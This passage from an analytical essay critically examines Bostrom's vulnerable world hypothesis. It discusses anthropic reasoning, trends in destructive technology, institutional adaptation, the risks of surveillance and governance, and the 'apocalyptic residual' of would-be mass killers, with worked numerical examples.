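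The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that survivors need not correct for this effect, because it does not bias estimates as survivorship bias normally would. Survival is more likely where the risk is low. Someone who wakes up in a house that might have had a gas leak could not have observed their own death, but waking up is still evidence that there was no serious leak. On this view, even the fact that humanity has not gone extinct is some evidence that the risk of extinction is low.

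The dispute matters much less for the main version of Bostrom's hypothesis, because an event that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent alive to remember it. Suppose that all 100 planets began with equal populations and that 50 of them suffered a catastrophe of this size. About 46 per cent of the people still alive would live on a planet with a catastrophe in its past. That is close to the 50 per cent of planets that actually had one, so the anthropic shadow almost disappears.

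People also remember disasters on this scale. The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed at least a third of Europe's population by most estimates, and chronicles, wills and mass graves document it in detail. If an invention had caused a comparable death toll in the past thousand years, historians would almost certainly know. The lack of any such case on record is therefore evidence about devastation at Bostrom's threshold, but weaker evidence about extinction, which he sets aside as a separate version of the hypothesis.

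The record is less reliable for small and early societies. If a village without writing ruined itself with some new technique three thousand years ago, archaeologists might find only abandoned houses and blame a drought. They can also easily make the opposite mistake, as they did with Easter Island, and blame a society's ruin on its own actions when something else caused it.

### Trends in place of a precedent

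Since the hypothesis concerns future technology, its defenders could offer evidence of a trend instead of a precedent. If the number of people one attacker can kill had risen steadily for a century, that would be reason to take the hypothesis seriously before a disaster happened.

The security expert Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, thinks there is such a trend. He accepts Pinker's evidence of a long-term decline in violence, but points out that it measures the average person with average technology, while Schneier is concerned with the most extreme person using the most extreme technology. He suspects that this person's power to destroy is growing exponentially, while society improves at a steadier pace. Pinker is therefore betting that destructive power will never overtake social improvement. This states the disagreement clearly,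 but Schneier gives no figures for the growth in destructive power.

Hanson finds those figures missing for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes. He also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. One unlikely scenario may call for more government and an equally unlikely one for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other.

The writer Kevin Kelly goes further in The Technium's *Myth of the Lone Villain*, an essay first published in 2012. He claims that one person acting alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He asked weapons experts and looked through lists of mass killers, and found that the most one person could kill was always in the hundreds. Later cases fit this pattern. In 2015, for example, a Germanwings pilot killed 149 other people by crashing his airliner. He had locked the captain out with a cockpit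 door that airlines had strengthened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out.

Kelly argues that the limit is social, because a more powerful weapon requires more people to build and operate it, and each additional person might refuse or talk. He calculates that the 19 hijackers of 2001 killed at most about 150 people each, and that the atomic bombs killed roughly one person for each of the 130,000 people the Manhattan Project employed.

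Kelly's calculation for the atomic bomb depends heavily on whom he counts. Twelve men flew the plane that bombed Hiroshima, where about 140,000 people had died by the end of 1945, or more than 11,000 for each man on board. Kelly could reply that the crew could not have acted without the organisation behind them. This is true of a new weapon, but less so of one that somebody steals or buys. His evidence for earlier centuries is also thin, since he checked only informally and nobody kept reliable lists of mass killers 2,000 years ago.

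Hanson also cites a comparison by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who worked with Bostrom. Sandberg used an index by the military historian Trevor Dupuy, which estimates how many people a weapon could kill in an hour under ideal conditions. The index rises faster than exponentially from early weapons to the hydrogen bomb. But when Sandberg divided it by cost, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equal, and the heavier weapons also required large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. This is the best quantitative evidence in the exchange, and it favours the sceptics. However, the index covers weapons that armies have bought, so it would omit a pathogen that no army wants.

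Deaths from actual attacks are also a noisy guide to any trend. In a comment below Schneier's essay, the anthropologist Scott Atran compares a great war to rolling two ones with a pair of dice, which has a 1 in 36 chance on each roll and about a 6 per cent chance of never happening in 100 rolls. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset found in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from luck. Attacks by individuals are more common than great wars, but the few worst ones, which would matter most to Bostrom, are too rare to reveal a trend quickly.

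Researchers could learn more from what people are able to do than from what they have done. The first draft of the human genome cost three billion dollars and was published about twenty years before Rees wrote. By 2021, sequencing a genome cost less than $1,000. That figure measures the cost of reading DNA, which by itself harms nobody, though it is often quoted as a warning. A 2018 report is more relevant. In it, a team in Edmonton, Canada, described making the extinct horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, which implied that somebody could make smallpox too. A useful data series would record how many people such work required in each decade, how much training they had, how long they took and what they spent. It would also have to include failures, since successful teams are the ones that publish.

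Progress in protective technology needs to be measured separately. Scientists developed Covid vaccines within a year, while forty years of work had produced no vaccine for AIDS. If the time needed to make and distribute a vaccine fell faster than the time needed to make a new pathogen, the world could become safer even as attackers grew more capable.

None of these measures would give certain warning. A graph of the largest bombs would have looked fairly flat until the summer of 1945, and an easy method of mass destruction could appear just as suddenly. A clear rise in the destruction individuals can cause would greatly strengthen Bostrom's case, but a flat trend would mainly count against gradual versions of the danger.

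The figures would also have to come from several countries, because a falling cost might have different effects under different laws. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in 1996, Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and bought back about 650,000 guns. Mass shootings there became much rarer, although attackers killed 15 people at Bondi Beach in 2025. Rifles had not become less deadly or harder to manufacture, so a graph of weapons technology alone would not have shown the change.

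## Holding governance fixed while technology changes

Australia changed its gun laws because of what one man did with semi-automatic rifles, and governments have often responded to dangerous technology in this way. Between 1968 and 1972, people hijacked or tried to hijack well over 100 American airliners. From January 1973 the US government made airlines screen every passenger, and hijackings there soon became rare, even though aeroplanes and pistols had not changed.

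Critics can object that the vulnerable world hypothesis leaves out how institutions respond to new technology. Bostrom imagines technology advancing for as long as people do research, while policing and global governance stay roughly as they are, until somebody invents something they can't handle. If institutions change because technology does, he is asking whether present governments could handle future weapons, when those governments would have changed by the time the weapons existed.

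### How governance has changed with technology

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Twelve years after the United States destroyed Hiroshima, governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material from power stations to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons must accept such inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. In 1997 the agency therefore adopted a stricter model agreement that lets its staff visit more sites and take samples to look for traces of hidden work, access that few governments would have given foreign officials in 1930.

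New technology made some of this control possible. From the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from satellites, so they could agree to limit missiles without first letting inspectors in.

Bostrom describes a similar process inside states. He expects cameras, data storage and computing to keep getting cheaper, and he thinks universal monitoring might then pay for itself by reducing the cost of police, courts and prisons. Limited policing is one of the three features of his semi-anarchic default condition. So by his own account, that feature could disappear without anybody acting on his hypothesis. He is less sure about the online world, where encryption helps people hide, but he notes that a state able to watch people type would not need to break their encryption.

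But stronger states don't always make the world safer. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He thinks better domestic surveillance is as likely to increase the danger of war between great powers as to reduce it, unless states also have a reliable way to settle their disputes. Governance and technology have changed together, but governance hasn't always changed in the safer direction that his critics' argument requires.

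Bostrom's defenders can reply that the default condition is a baseline for comparison. An engineer may calculate when a river will rise above the present flood wall to help a town decide how high to build, without believing that the wall will stay the same height. This is a good answer to the objection that Bostrom predicts institutions will not change. But if institutions already adapt, like a town that raises its wall a little after every flood, we also need to know whether they are adapting quickly enough.

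Suppose that the danger from technology rises by 2 points a year on some scale, and that institutions can only handle the level of danger that existed ten years earlier. They are always 20 points behind. If technology speeds up and the danger rises by 4 points a year, the same ten-year delay leaves them 40 points behind. The world stays safe only while this gap is smaller than the amount of failure the world can absorb.

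Holding governance fixed means assuming that governance never responds to new technology, so the gap between them grows without limit. A very optimistic critic assumes that it responds with almost no delay. The history of hijacking and of nuclear inspection suggests a delay of between five years and several decades, and in both cases governments learned from failures that civilization could survive. The same delay would be far too long for a pathogen that killed billions on its first release.

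### Control before invention

Bostrom's definition of the default condition leaves out how societies choose what to research, so Ćirković thinks Bostrom assumes that invention stays anarchic. Ćirković argues that if governments directed research itself, they would already be making the world less anarchic.

Bostrom treats research oversight as a partial measure. He wants funders and ethics committees to consider whether a project might later make bioterrorism easier. But a country could supervise its laboratories very well and still count as semi-anarchic if its policing were ordinary. According to the hypothesis, a world of such countries would almost certainly ruin itself if research continued. Ćirković gives a reason to doubt that, although he presents his proposals as additions to Bostrom's programme rather than a refutation of it.

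Ćirković also mentions settling space as a solution, which neither Bostrom nor his critics discuss. People could then develop and test risky technologies far from most of humanity. He admits that this is not a near-term prospect, and it would help little against a danger that can travel between settlements, such as a weapon or an ideology.

### Hazards and the societies they strike

Researchers who study floods, earthquakes and climate change usually divide risk into four parts, and Cremer and Kemp want those who study global catastrophe to do the same. When a river floods, the water is the hazard, the number of people living on the flood plain is the exposure, and the weakness of their houses is the vulnerability. The response is what people do about the danger, and it can create new risks, as when a town builds a dam that later bursts.

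Bostrom uses "vulnerability" for a whole situation in which some technology leads to devastation by default, while disaster researchers use it for a weakness in whatever a hazard strikes.

Studying only the hazard can be misleading. Cremer and Kemp point out that even a moderate volcanic eruption could be catastrophic if it disrupted critical infrastructure. They also consider cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This may look fairly safe when studied alone, but if a war or a solar storm stopped the spraying for a long time, the suppressed warming would arrive very quickly.

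Their point matters for Bostrom because the same invention can fall on either side of his threshold. Suppose an engineered virus would infect 60 per cent of humanity and kill 30 per cent of those infected. It would kill 18 per cent of the world's population, above the 15 per cent that he counts as devastation. If air filters and masks reduced infections to 40 per cent, the toll would be 12 per cent. Better treatment that cut the death rate among the infected to 20 per cent would also bring it to 12 per cent. The virus would be as dangerous as before in both cases, but filters and masks would make the society less exposed, and treatment would make it less vulnerable.

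Bostrom recommends public health work, outbreak monitoring and better air filters, but gives them only a few lines because they protect against only some black balls. A virus that killed 90 per cent of those infected would still cross his threshold if at least 17 per cent of people caught it. The criticism of his priorities is still fair, because he devotes far more space to stopping attackers than to making their attacks less deadly. Kemp has continued to work on catastrophes that arise from interacting systems, most recently as a contributor to Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*.

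A society can also become more vulnerable without inventing anything dangerous. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim suggests that harmless and mildly harmful inventions can accumulate until civilization depends on so many connected systems that the failure of one causes the rest to fail. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

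His example is farming. An old family farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and if a horse died the farmer could often borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips, internet access and software on distant servers. If the servers failed, a dairy farmer might not know what feed was in stock, and many farms would have the same problem on the same day.

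If a system stops whenever any one of its N parts fails, and part i fails with probability Fᵢ independently of the others, its chance of stopping is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N).

If the system has three parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, it has about a 3 per cent chance of stopping that year. With fifty such parts, the chance is about 40 per cent. If the farmer keeps spares and can replace a failed part nine times out of ten, the chance with fifty parts falls to about 5 per cent.

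Manheim says his argument would fail if any of its assumptions were false. He assumes that at least one critical system keeps becoming more efficient at the expense of resilience, that economic growth doesn't make spare capacity so cheap that everyone has it, and that some failures remain hard to foresee. Computer networks look like a counterexample, because engineers design them to keep working when components fail, but he replies that engineers can plan only for the faults they expect. This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't show that collapse is nearly certain, since people also learn from small failures and add spares where they were missing.

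His argument bears on Bostrom's remedies. Even police who could watch everyone perfectly would not prevent a collapse that no one intended. A worldwide monitoring system would also be another large system on which everything else depended, so its designers would have to consider what happens when it fails.

### Anarchy and hierarchy

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has long argued that political order has to adapt to the destructive power of weapons. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he describes how the area that people must govern together to be safe has grown as the range of weapons has increased. Nuclear missiles can reach everywhere, so he thinks independent states can no longer provide security on their own. But he thinks people can be killed by a government as well as for lack of one, while many theorists see only one of these dangers. His model is the early United States, whose founders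 wanted to prevent both war among the states and domination by a strong central government. He calls such an order, in which the members restrain one another, a "negarchy".

Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* compares this idea with a world state that would hold all war-making weapons. Deudney objects that such a state could kill its own citizens with impunity, a danger he calls "death by state". He also thinks it is unnecessary, because a world government would have no foreign enemies and so could do without the armies and secrecy that make ordinary states dangerous to their own people.

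Deudney's point reveals a gap in Bostrom's framing. Bostrom defines the default condition entirely by too little control, and considers the dangers of too much control only later, when he weighs costs and benefits. Yet too much control could itself cause devastation as he defines it. In a note, he imagines rulers with automated police and robot workers, who could kill much of their population without fearing a revolt or an economic crash. He thinks the same technology would often remove their motive, since they could stay in power without killing anyone and would have ample wealth. Tabarrok adds that states have come closer than anyone else to Bostrom's threshold. By his figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than a tenth of humanity, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people.

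Craig doubts that Deudney's alternative could work, citing the first attempt to build it. In early 1946 a committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal proposed that the United States gradually hand its atomic materials and knowledge to a United Nations agency, which would inspect every country. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the Americans still had their bombs. President Truman's advisers, who had just learned of Soviet atomic spying, feared that Stalin would cheat. The American military chiefs thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was too weak. The financier Bernard Baruch then presented a tougher version, in which the Security Council could punish violators and no country could veto the punishment. Craig thinks there was no chance Stalin would accept this.

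Craig concludes that nuclear powers will disarm only under a government strong enough to guarantee that everyone else has disarmed too, and that they will reject such a government if one of them dominates it. The looser kind of order Deudney wants would in practice be dominated by the United States, so China and Russia would refuse to join.

This history supports Bostrom's pessimism about cooperation where vital security interests are at stake. It is also a serious problem for his remedy, because the distrust that defeated a fairly modest agency in 1946 would be stronger against a body that could impose its will on every nation. In 1957, however, governments created a weaker agency, which has helped keep the number of nuclear states at nine.

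### Growth as protection

Tabarrok thinks open societies with rapid economic growth offer better protection than central control. He grants for the sake of argument that the urn contains black balls, but supposes that each has at least one antidote, such as a vaccine for a virus. If an urn holds only a black ball and its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time have an even chance of drawing the black ball first. If they draw both together, the danger never arises. Tabarrok concludes that more inventors working at once make the world safer. He also argues that faster progress shortens the time between a danger and its antidote.

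He expects a worldwide surveillance state to want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep its own position, and to suppress inventions that might strengthen its rivals, including some antidotes to dangerous technologies. Existing states already subsidise fossil fuels and other things that harm their citizens, so he sees no reason to think that a state able to reduce global risks would do so. Bans can also stop the wrong people. If the United Nations prohibited laser enrichment of uranium, companies making fuel for power stations would obey and North Korea might not.

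Much of this is persuasive as a criticism of governments, but the argument for speed leaves out the time that institutions need. Suppose that a dangerous technology will arrive in twenty years and its antidote in thirty, and that governments need fifteen years to build an inspection system that would control the technology. The system is ready five years before the danger. If technology advances twice as fast, the danger arrives in ten years and the antidote in fifteen. The gap between them has halved, as Tabarrok says, but the inspection system still takes fifteen years, so faster progress has created a five-year dangerous period that wouldn't otherwise have existed.

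It is also uncertain whether every dangerous technology has an antidote. Tabarrok assumes that a technologically mature civilization would be safe, and infers from this that every danger has one. Bostrom allows that destruction may keep its advantage even at technological maturity. Tabarrok's position is closer to ordinary policy than his attack on the surveillance state suggests, since he accepts that moderate international oversight of a few risky technologies could bring real benefits.

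### Acting in humanity's name

Security scholars use the word "securitisation" for when leaders persuade people that something they value faces a threat to its survival, and so justify measures that normal politics would rule out. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) apply the idea to people who want to protect humanity as a whole. Governments have usually claimed exceptional powers in the name of a nation. To protect humanity instead, somebody has to decide what humanity's interests are, and Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would present the interests of powerful states as everybody's. They call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign of where this thinking can lead.

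They also distinguish threats, which are specific and close, like an army at the border, from risks, which are conditions that make some future harm possible. A state of emergency declared against an army can end when the army leaves. But nobody could ever announce that the urn was free of black balls, so powers justified by the possibility of one would have no natural end.

Cremer and Kemp offer evidence that governments do use danger in this way. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its powers formed part of the basis for the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president sole authority to launch them and to keep far more of its military work secret. Governance did change along with technology in this case, but it became less democratic. Cremer and Kemp also cite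 a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the disaster. That result could be misleading, because governments may claim the most power in disasters that are worse in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

They add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This counts against confident claims that surveillance works, though American agencies never had anything like the constant video and audio monitoring of Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon. Ćirković also worries that oppressive surveillance might create some of the people it is meant to stop.

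Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry misread Bostrom. He argues that Bostrom's measures would increase the danger of totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat, and that something like the Panopticon might be necessary if the world is unlucky enough. This is an accurate account of Bostrom's argument. But a government would have to estimate the threat before it could keep its powers in proportion, and the officials making the estimate would often be the ones who gained the powers.

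### Slow treaties and short warnings

Bostrom argues that institutions can't wait until a black ball comes into view before they adapt. If he is right, the objection that institutions adapt is much weaker. His main evidence is the Cold War, when both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them. Getting rid of most of their weapons would have reduced the danger and saved a great deal of money, since he estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Instead, the total number of warheads rose to about 70,000 in 1986. It has since fallen to roughly 12,000, still enough to devastate civilization. Such progress can also stop, as it may have when the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

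International agreements take time to negotiate because someone has to explain why they are necessary, answer objections, settle the terms and set up the institutions. One reluctant country can hold up the rest for years, and by the time it agrees another may have changed its mind. Bostrom admits that the record is mixed, since governments dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer but have done much less well with climate change. A single dominant power could act faster, but he notes that a world with such a power would already have a form of global governance.

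Society may get very little warning of a dangerous technology. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Bostrom thinks the warning time could even be negative, if people denied the danger or if nobody could explain it publicly without revealing how to do it.

A simple example shows why these two periods matter. Suppose governments recognise a danger five years before anyone can use it, but take twenty years to build a strong system of policing and global governance. That isn't unusually slow, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force twenty-five years after Hiroshima. Suppose also that each year without protection carries a 5 per cent chance of devastation, and that the finished system removes the danger completely.

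| What governments do | Dangerous period | Chance of devastation |
|---|---|---|
| Start building the strong system when they recognise the danger | 15 years at 5% a year | 54% |
| Start ten years before that | 5 years at 5% a year | 23% |
| Start fifteen years before that | None | 0 |
| Start when they recognise the danger, but also introduce partial measures within five years that cut the annual chance to 1% | 15 years at 1% a year | 14% |

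Starting early helps a great deal, as Bostrom says. But quick partial measures, such as screening DNA orders and storing vaccines, do better in this example than starting the strong system ten years early. These measures fail if the danger is sudden and severe enough. With no warning and a 50% chance of devastation each year, the world would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the twenty years needed to build the strong system, and only protection that already existed could help.

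Governments can't know fifteen years ahead when they will need a strong system, so in practice they would have to keep one ready at all times. Bostrom suggests that they could build one and leave most of it switched off. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a future government might switch on for its own purposes. Designers could reduce the risk by requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and by showing officials only the information they needed. Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. But the calm-time project could equally make later abuse easier, because the cameras would already be in place.

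### From the hypothesis to surveillance and world governance

Bostrom settles on policing and global governance largely by ruling out alternatives such as secrecy, controls on materials and the threat of punishment. He is right that none of these alternatives is a general solution.

But Bostrom considers these measures mostly one at a time, and governments would use them together. Suppose that 10,000 people try to use a new weapon, and that each of four separate barriers stops 80 per cent of the attempts that reach it. Only 16 attempts, or 0.16 per cent, succeed. If each success destroys a city, the result is horrifying but probably below Bostrom's threshold for deaths. If one success can kill billions, the barriers have failed. More attempts would also succeed if the people who got past one barrier were unusually good at getting past the others. Ordinary measures in combination might therefore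 be enough for many black balls, though not for the most extreme ones.

The claim that the urn contains a black ball doesn't imply that strong policing and global governance are necessary, because vaccines, research oversight, sturdier infrastructure or a set of partial barriers might keep people safe. The formal statement of the hypothesis does imply that they are necessary, because it includes the claim that these other responses will fail. That claim needs evidence, like the rest of the hypothesis.

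Even the formal statement does not justify a worldwide surveillance state, because some black balls would require less political change than others. A system strong enough to stop them all could also put rulers in power who are negligent, as Tabarrok expects, or murderous, as Deudney fears.

Whether a permanent strong system is worth having depends on how the danger of such rulers compares with the danger of the black ball. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger like the one in the table will appear in the next fifty years, that the system has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning into a lasting tyranny, and that tyranny and devastation are equally bad. Over fifty years the chance of tyranny is about 5 per cent. If no other measures work, the system prevents a risk of devastation of 0.20 × 54 per cent, or about 11 per cent, so it is worth having. If partial measures work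 as well as they do in the table, the remaining risk is 0.20 × 14 per cent, or about 3 per cent, and people are better off without the system. If the chance of tyranny is 0.5 per cent a year, it reaches about 22 per cent over fifty years, and people are better off without the system in both cases.

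## The people who would use a civilization-ending technology

Bostrom wants near-perfect policing mainly because the wide range of motives in his default condition includes those of the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilization whatever the consequences for themselves. He doubts that any realistic effort to change people could leave no one in this group. If he is right, the danger from a weapon that is easy enough to make depends on little more than population size. But if motives depend heavily on how people live, society has more influence over the danger than he allows.

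### One person in a million

Bostrom argues that any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting to cause mass destruction, whether from ideological hatred, a desire for revenge, a delusion, an extortion plot or simple curiosity, so in a large enough population somebody will. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would act on such a motive despite any threat of punishment, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

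In *Existential Terrorism*, a study of whether terrorists could end humanity, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) use the same argument but give a vaguer number. They think it almost certain that "at least a handful" of people would decide to exterminate humanity. A large population makes it unlikely that the group is empty, but population size alone doesn't show whether it contains five people or 8,000.

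Airline pilots provide a rough check on Bostrom's guess, because a pilot who is willing to die can kill a hundred or more people. Since 1990 investigators have attributed at least three airliner crashes to a pilot's deliberate act, including the Germanwings crash of 2015. Perhaps half a million to a million people have flown airliners in that time, which suggests that at least three to six pilots per million have done this, even though airlines screen their pilots. Bostrom's guess is not absurd by this measure, but a suicidal pilot who kills his passengers may have no wish to destroy a city.

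The size of the residual also depends on the weapon. Bostrom lists motives such as extortion and curiosity, which might lead someone to blow up a city but hardly to end the world. He compares such people to the hackers who have shut down city services for ransom, but accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. He also expects the first attack to give other people the idea, so the number could grow quickly.

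### From motive to devastation

An attacker who wants to use a weapon must also get the materials, have the skill, keep going until the work is finished and escape notice. The table shows how 8,000 willing people would fare at each of these steps for two imaginary weapons.

| | Difficult weapon | Easy weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Want to use it | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Can get the materials | 2,000 (1 in 4) | 7,200 (9 in 10) |
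| Have the skill | 200 (1 in 10) | 5,760 (8 in 10) |
| Keep going until they finish | 50 (1 in 4) | 2,880 (1 in 2) |
| Escape notice | 25 (1 in 2) | 1,440 (1 in 2) |

If each successful attack kills a million people, the difficult weapon kills 25 million, about 0.3 per cent of humanity. The easy weapon kills 1.44 billion, which is above Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent. Whether the same 8,000 people can devastate civilization therefore depends on steps that societies partly control.

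The steps may not be independent. Severe delusions can make a person more willing to attack but less competent and persistent, in which case fewer attackers would succeed than the table suggests. A disciplined fanatic, however, might be unusually good at every step.

The number shrinks much further if attackers need help. Bostrom's pathogen scenario takes five people. If one person in a million belongs to the residual, a city of five million contains five of them on average, and they would have to find one another without alerting anyone else. Kallenborn and Ackerman find this somewhat reassuring, because they think a lone person may want to end the world for almost any reason, while a group usually needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies include that goal.

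Members of a group can also change their minds. In the early 1970s, a small Chicago group called RISE planned to kill off humanity with germs and repopulate the Earth with its own enlightened members. Some of its recruits went to the authorities, and the group never carried out the attack. However, not everyone in a group has to share its aim. Most followers of Aum Shinrikyo knew nothing about its weapons programme.

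### What halving the residual would achieve

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be. If a technology lets an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks it is about equally likely to let that person kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed to reach his threshold of 1.2 billion deaths therefore varies just as widely.

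| Deaths per attack | Successful attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 120 |
| 100 million | 12 |
| 1 billion | 2 |
| Everyone | 1 |

Suppose 200 people would attack successfully. Halving their number to 100 prevents devastation only if each attack kills about ten million people. If each attack kills a million, even 200 attackers are too few to devastate civilization, and with any of the stronger weapons, 100 are still more than enough.

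The general result follows from the same idea. Let R be the number of people who would attack successfully, and N the number of successful attacks needed. Devastation follows if R is at least N. Halving R therefore helps only if N lies between R/2 and R. If N is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over k powers of ten, it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100. The chance that it lies between R/2 and R is

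log₁₀(2)/k = 0.301/k.

This is 10 percentage points when k is 3 and 5 points when k is 6, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

Percentage points and per cent are the same here only if devastation was certain before the halving. This is roughly true of a Type-1 vulnerability, since the existing attackers are already enough to cause devastation. N must then lie between 1 and R, so k is log₁₀(R). The low end of Bostrom's range, 5 per cent, therefore corresponds to a million successful attackers, and the high end, 10 per cent, to a thousand. With 25 successful attackers, as for the difficult weapon above, halving the number would reduce the risk by about 22 per cent.

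The result depends entirely on the assumption that N is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If people knew that a particular weapon would require between 1,000 and 10,000 attacks, k would be 1, and halving the number of attackers could remove 30 percentage points of risk. If N were spread evenly on an ordinary scale from 1 to R, halving R would halve the risk.

The calculation also treats R as a fixed number, but each attempt might fail. Suppose one success is enough to cause devastation, and many people, each with a small, independent chance of success, make it 95 per cent likely within ten years. The chance of escaping is then 5 per cent. Halving the number of people raises that chance to the square root of 0.05, or about 22 per cent, so the risk falls to 78 per cent. This benefit is larger than Bostrom's estimate, and it would give governments more time to find a defence.

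Larger reductions in the number of attackers also lower the probability much more. Cutting the number to a tenth lowers the probability by 1/k, which is 33 percentage points when k is 3 and 17 when k is 6. Bostrom's estimate is therefore a good argument against relying on modest improvements in human nature, but not against every attempt to reduce the residual. He also suggests that modest improvements could help indirectly, because a slightly kinder population might find it easier to cooperate and build better institutions.

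### Groups and individuals who wanted mass death

Research on existential risk long paid more attention to weapons than to the people who might use them. In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) tried to correct this by dividing the possible agents into five types: superintelligent machines, individuals with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. The list excludes most political terrorists and governments, because they want to rule or reform a society and so need it to survive.

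Torres argues that anyone who deliberately sought human extinction would have to want everyone else to die and accept their own death. No notable group has met both conditions. Thirty-nine members of the American cult Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997, but they didn't try to kill the rest of humanity. Aum wanted to start an apocalyptic war but expected its own members to survive it, and RISE's members also planned to survive.

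This is reassuring about extinction but less so about Bostrom's threshold, which an attacker could cross while hoping to survive. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, later separated culprits by whether they want to kill much of humanity, destroy civilization, start an apocalyptic war or cause extinction. People with any of these aims could cause devastation in Bostrom's sense. Ted Kaczynski, for example, who killed three people with mail bombs, wanted industrial civilization to collapse but did not want humanity to die out.

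Torres also thinks that the two teenagers who murdered 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999 would probably have destroyed the world if they could, though nobody can know this. They had planned to kill hundreds, but they chose a school they knew and hated. Many people who want revenge on particular enemies may not want to kill strangers on another continent.

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three kinds of belief that could unite a group around ending the world. Some people think a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists think other species would be better off without humans. Strong negative utilitarians, who think the aim of morality is to minimize suffering, might conclude that a world without people is best. Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted this last view.

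They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to end humanity in the near or medium term, mainly because the few groups that wanted to were far from able to. Their study supports Bostrom's claim that such motives exist but gives little reason to expect disaster soon. It is weaker evidence about a future in which the weapon is easy to make, since Aum's failures owed much to the difficulty of the work.

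*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that after Aum's subway attack and the anthrax letters of 2001, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with unconventional weapons within five or ten years. Those attacks may have failed to occur because very few people wanted to carry one out, or because those who did lacked the ability. An easy weapon would be much more dangerous if lack of ability was the reason, but there are too few cases to tell. This is why NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats one cult as a key data point on bioterrorism.

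### How circumstances produce the residual

Critics who emphasize social causes can object that people aren't born into the apocalyptic residual. Ćirković compares it to the richest 1 per cent, a group whose members change every year. He thinks researchers should ask what experiences make someone want to destroy the world, and he proposes totalitarianism as an important part of the answer.

Ćirković calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities send her to a labour brigade. The army later recruits her to work at a secret radio base, where she picks up a message from another planet urging humans to stay silent. She has come to despise humanity, so she replies and invites an invasion. Ćirković thinks totalitarianism can produce such people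 in two ways. Some adopt its contempt for human life, while others are so disillusioned by what they suffer that they come to hate everyone.

Bostrom's remedy could therefore start a vicious circle. Governments expand surveillance to stop the residual, the surveillance becomes oppressive and drives more people into the residual, and governments respond with more surveillance. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe a similar circle that begins with an attack. They add that an aspiring dictator could use an attack as a pretext, as the Nazis used the Reichstag fire of 1933.

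The mechanism is plausible, but Ćirković's main illustration is fictional, and he doesn't estimate how many people it affects. The best-known real cases also fit poorly. Aum arose in democratic Japan, and RISE and Kaczynski in the United States. Dictatorships may hide such cases or arrest people before anyone hears of them, so this list could be misleading. Ćirković also defines totalitarianism broadly enough to include ideologies, and Aum's leader did control his followers' lives. But that would make the problem closed sects rather than state surveillance.

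Surveillance could reduce the number of attacks even if it created more attackers. In the earlier example of an easy weapon, 2,880 people finish their work and half of them, 1,440, escape notice. If surveillance let only 1 per cent escape, there would be about 29 successful attacks. If it also doubled the number of people who wanted to attack, there would be about 58. It would have to multiply the attackers by 50 to cancel its benefit. Ćirković's warning is more serious where a few successes are enough, or where the new recruits work for the government. Ye did her damage from inside a military base, and a radicalized surveillance officer might know how to avoid detection.

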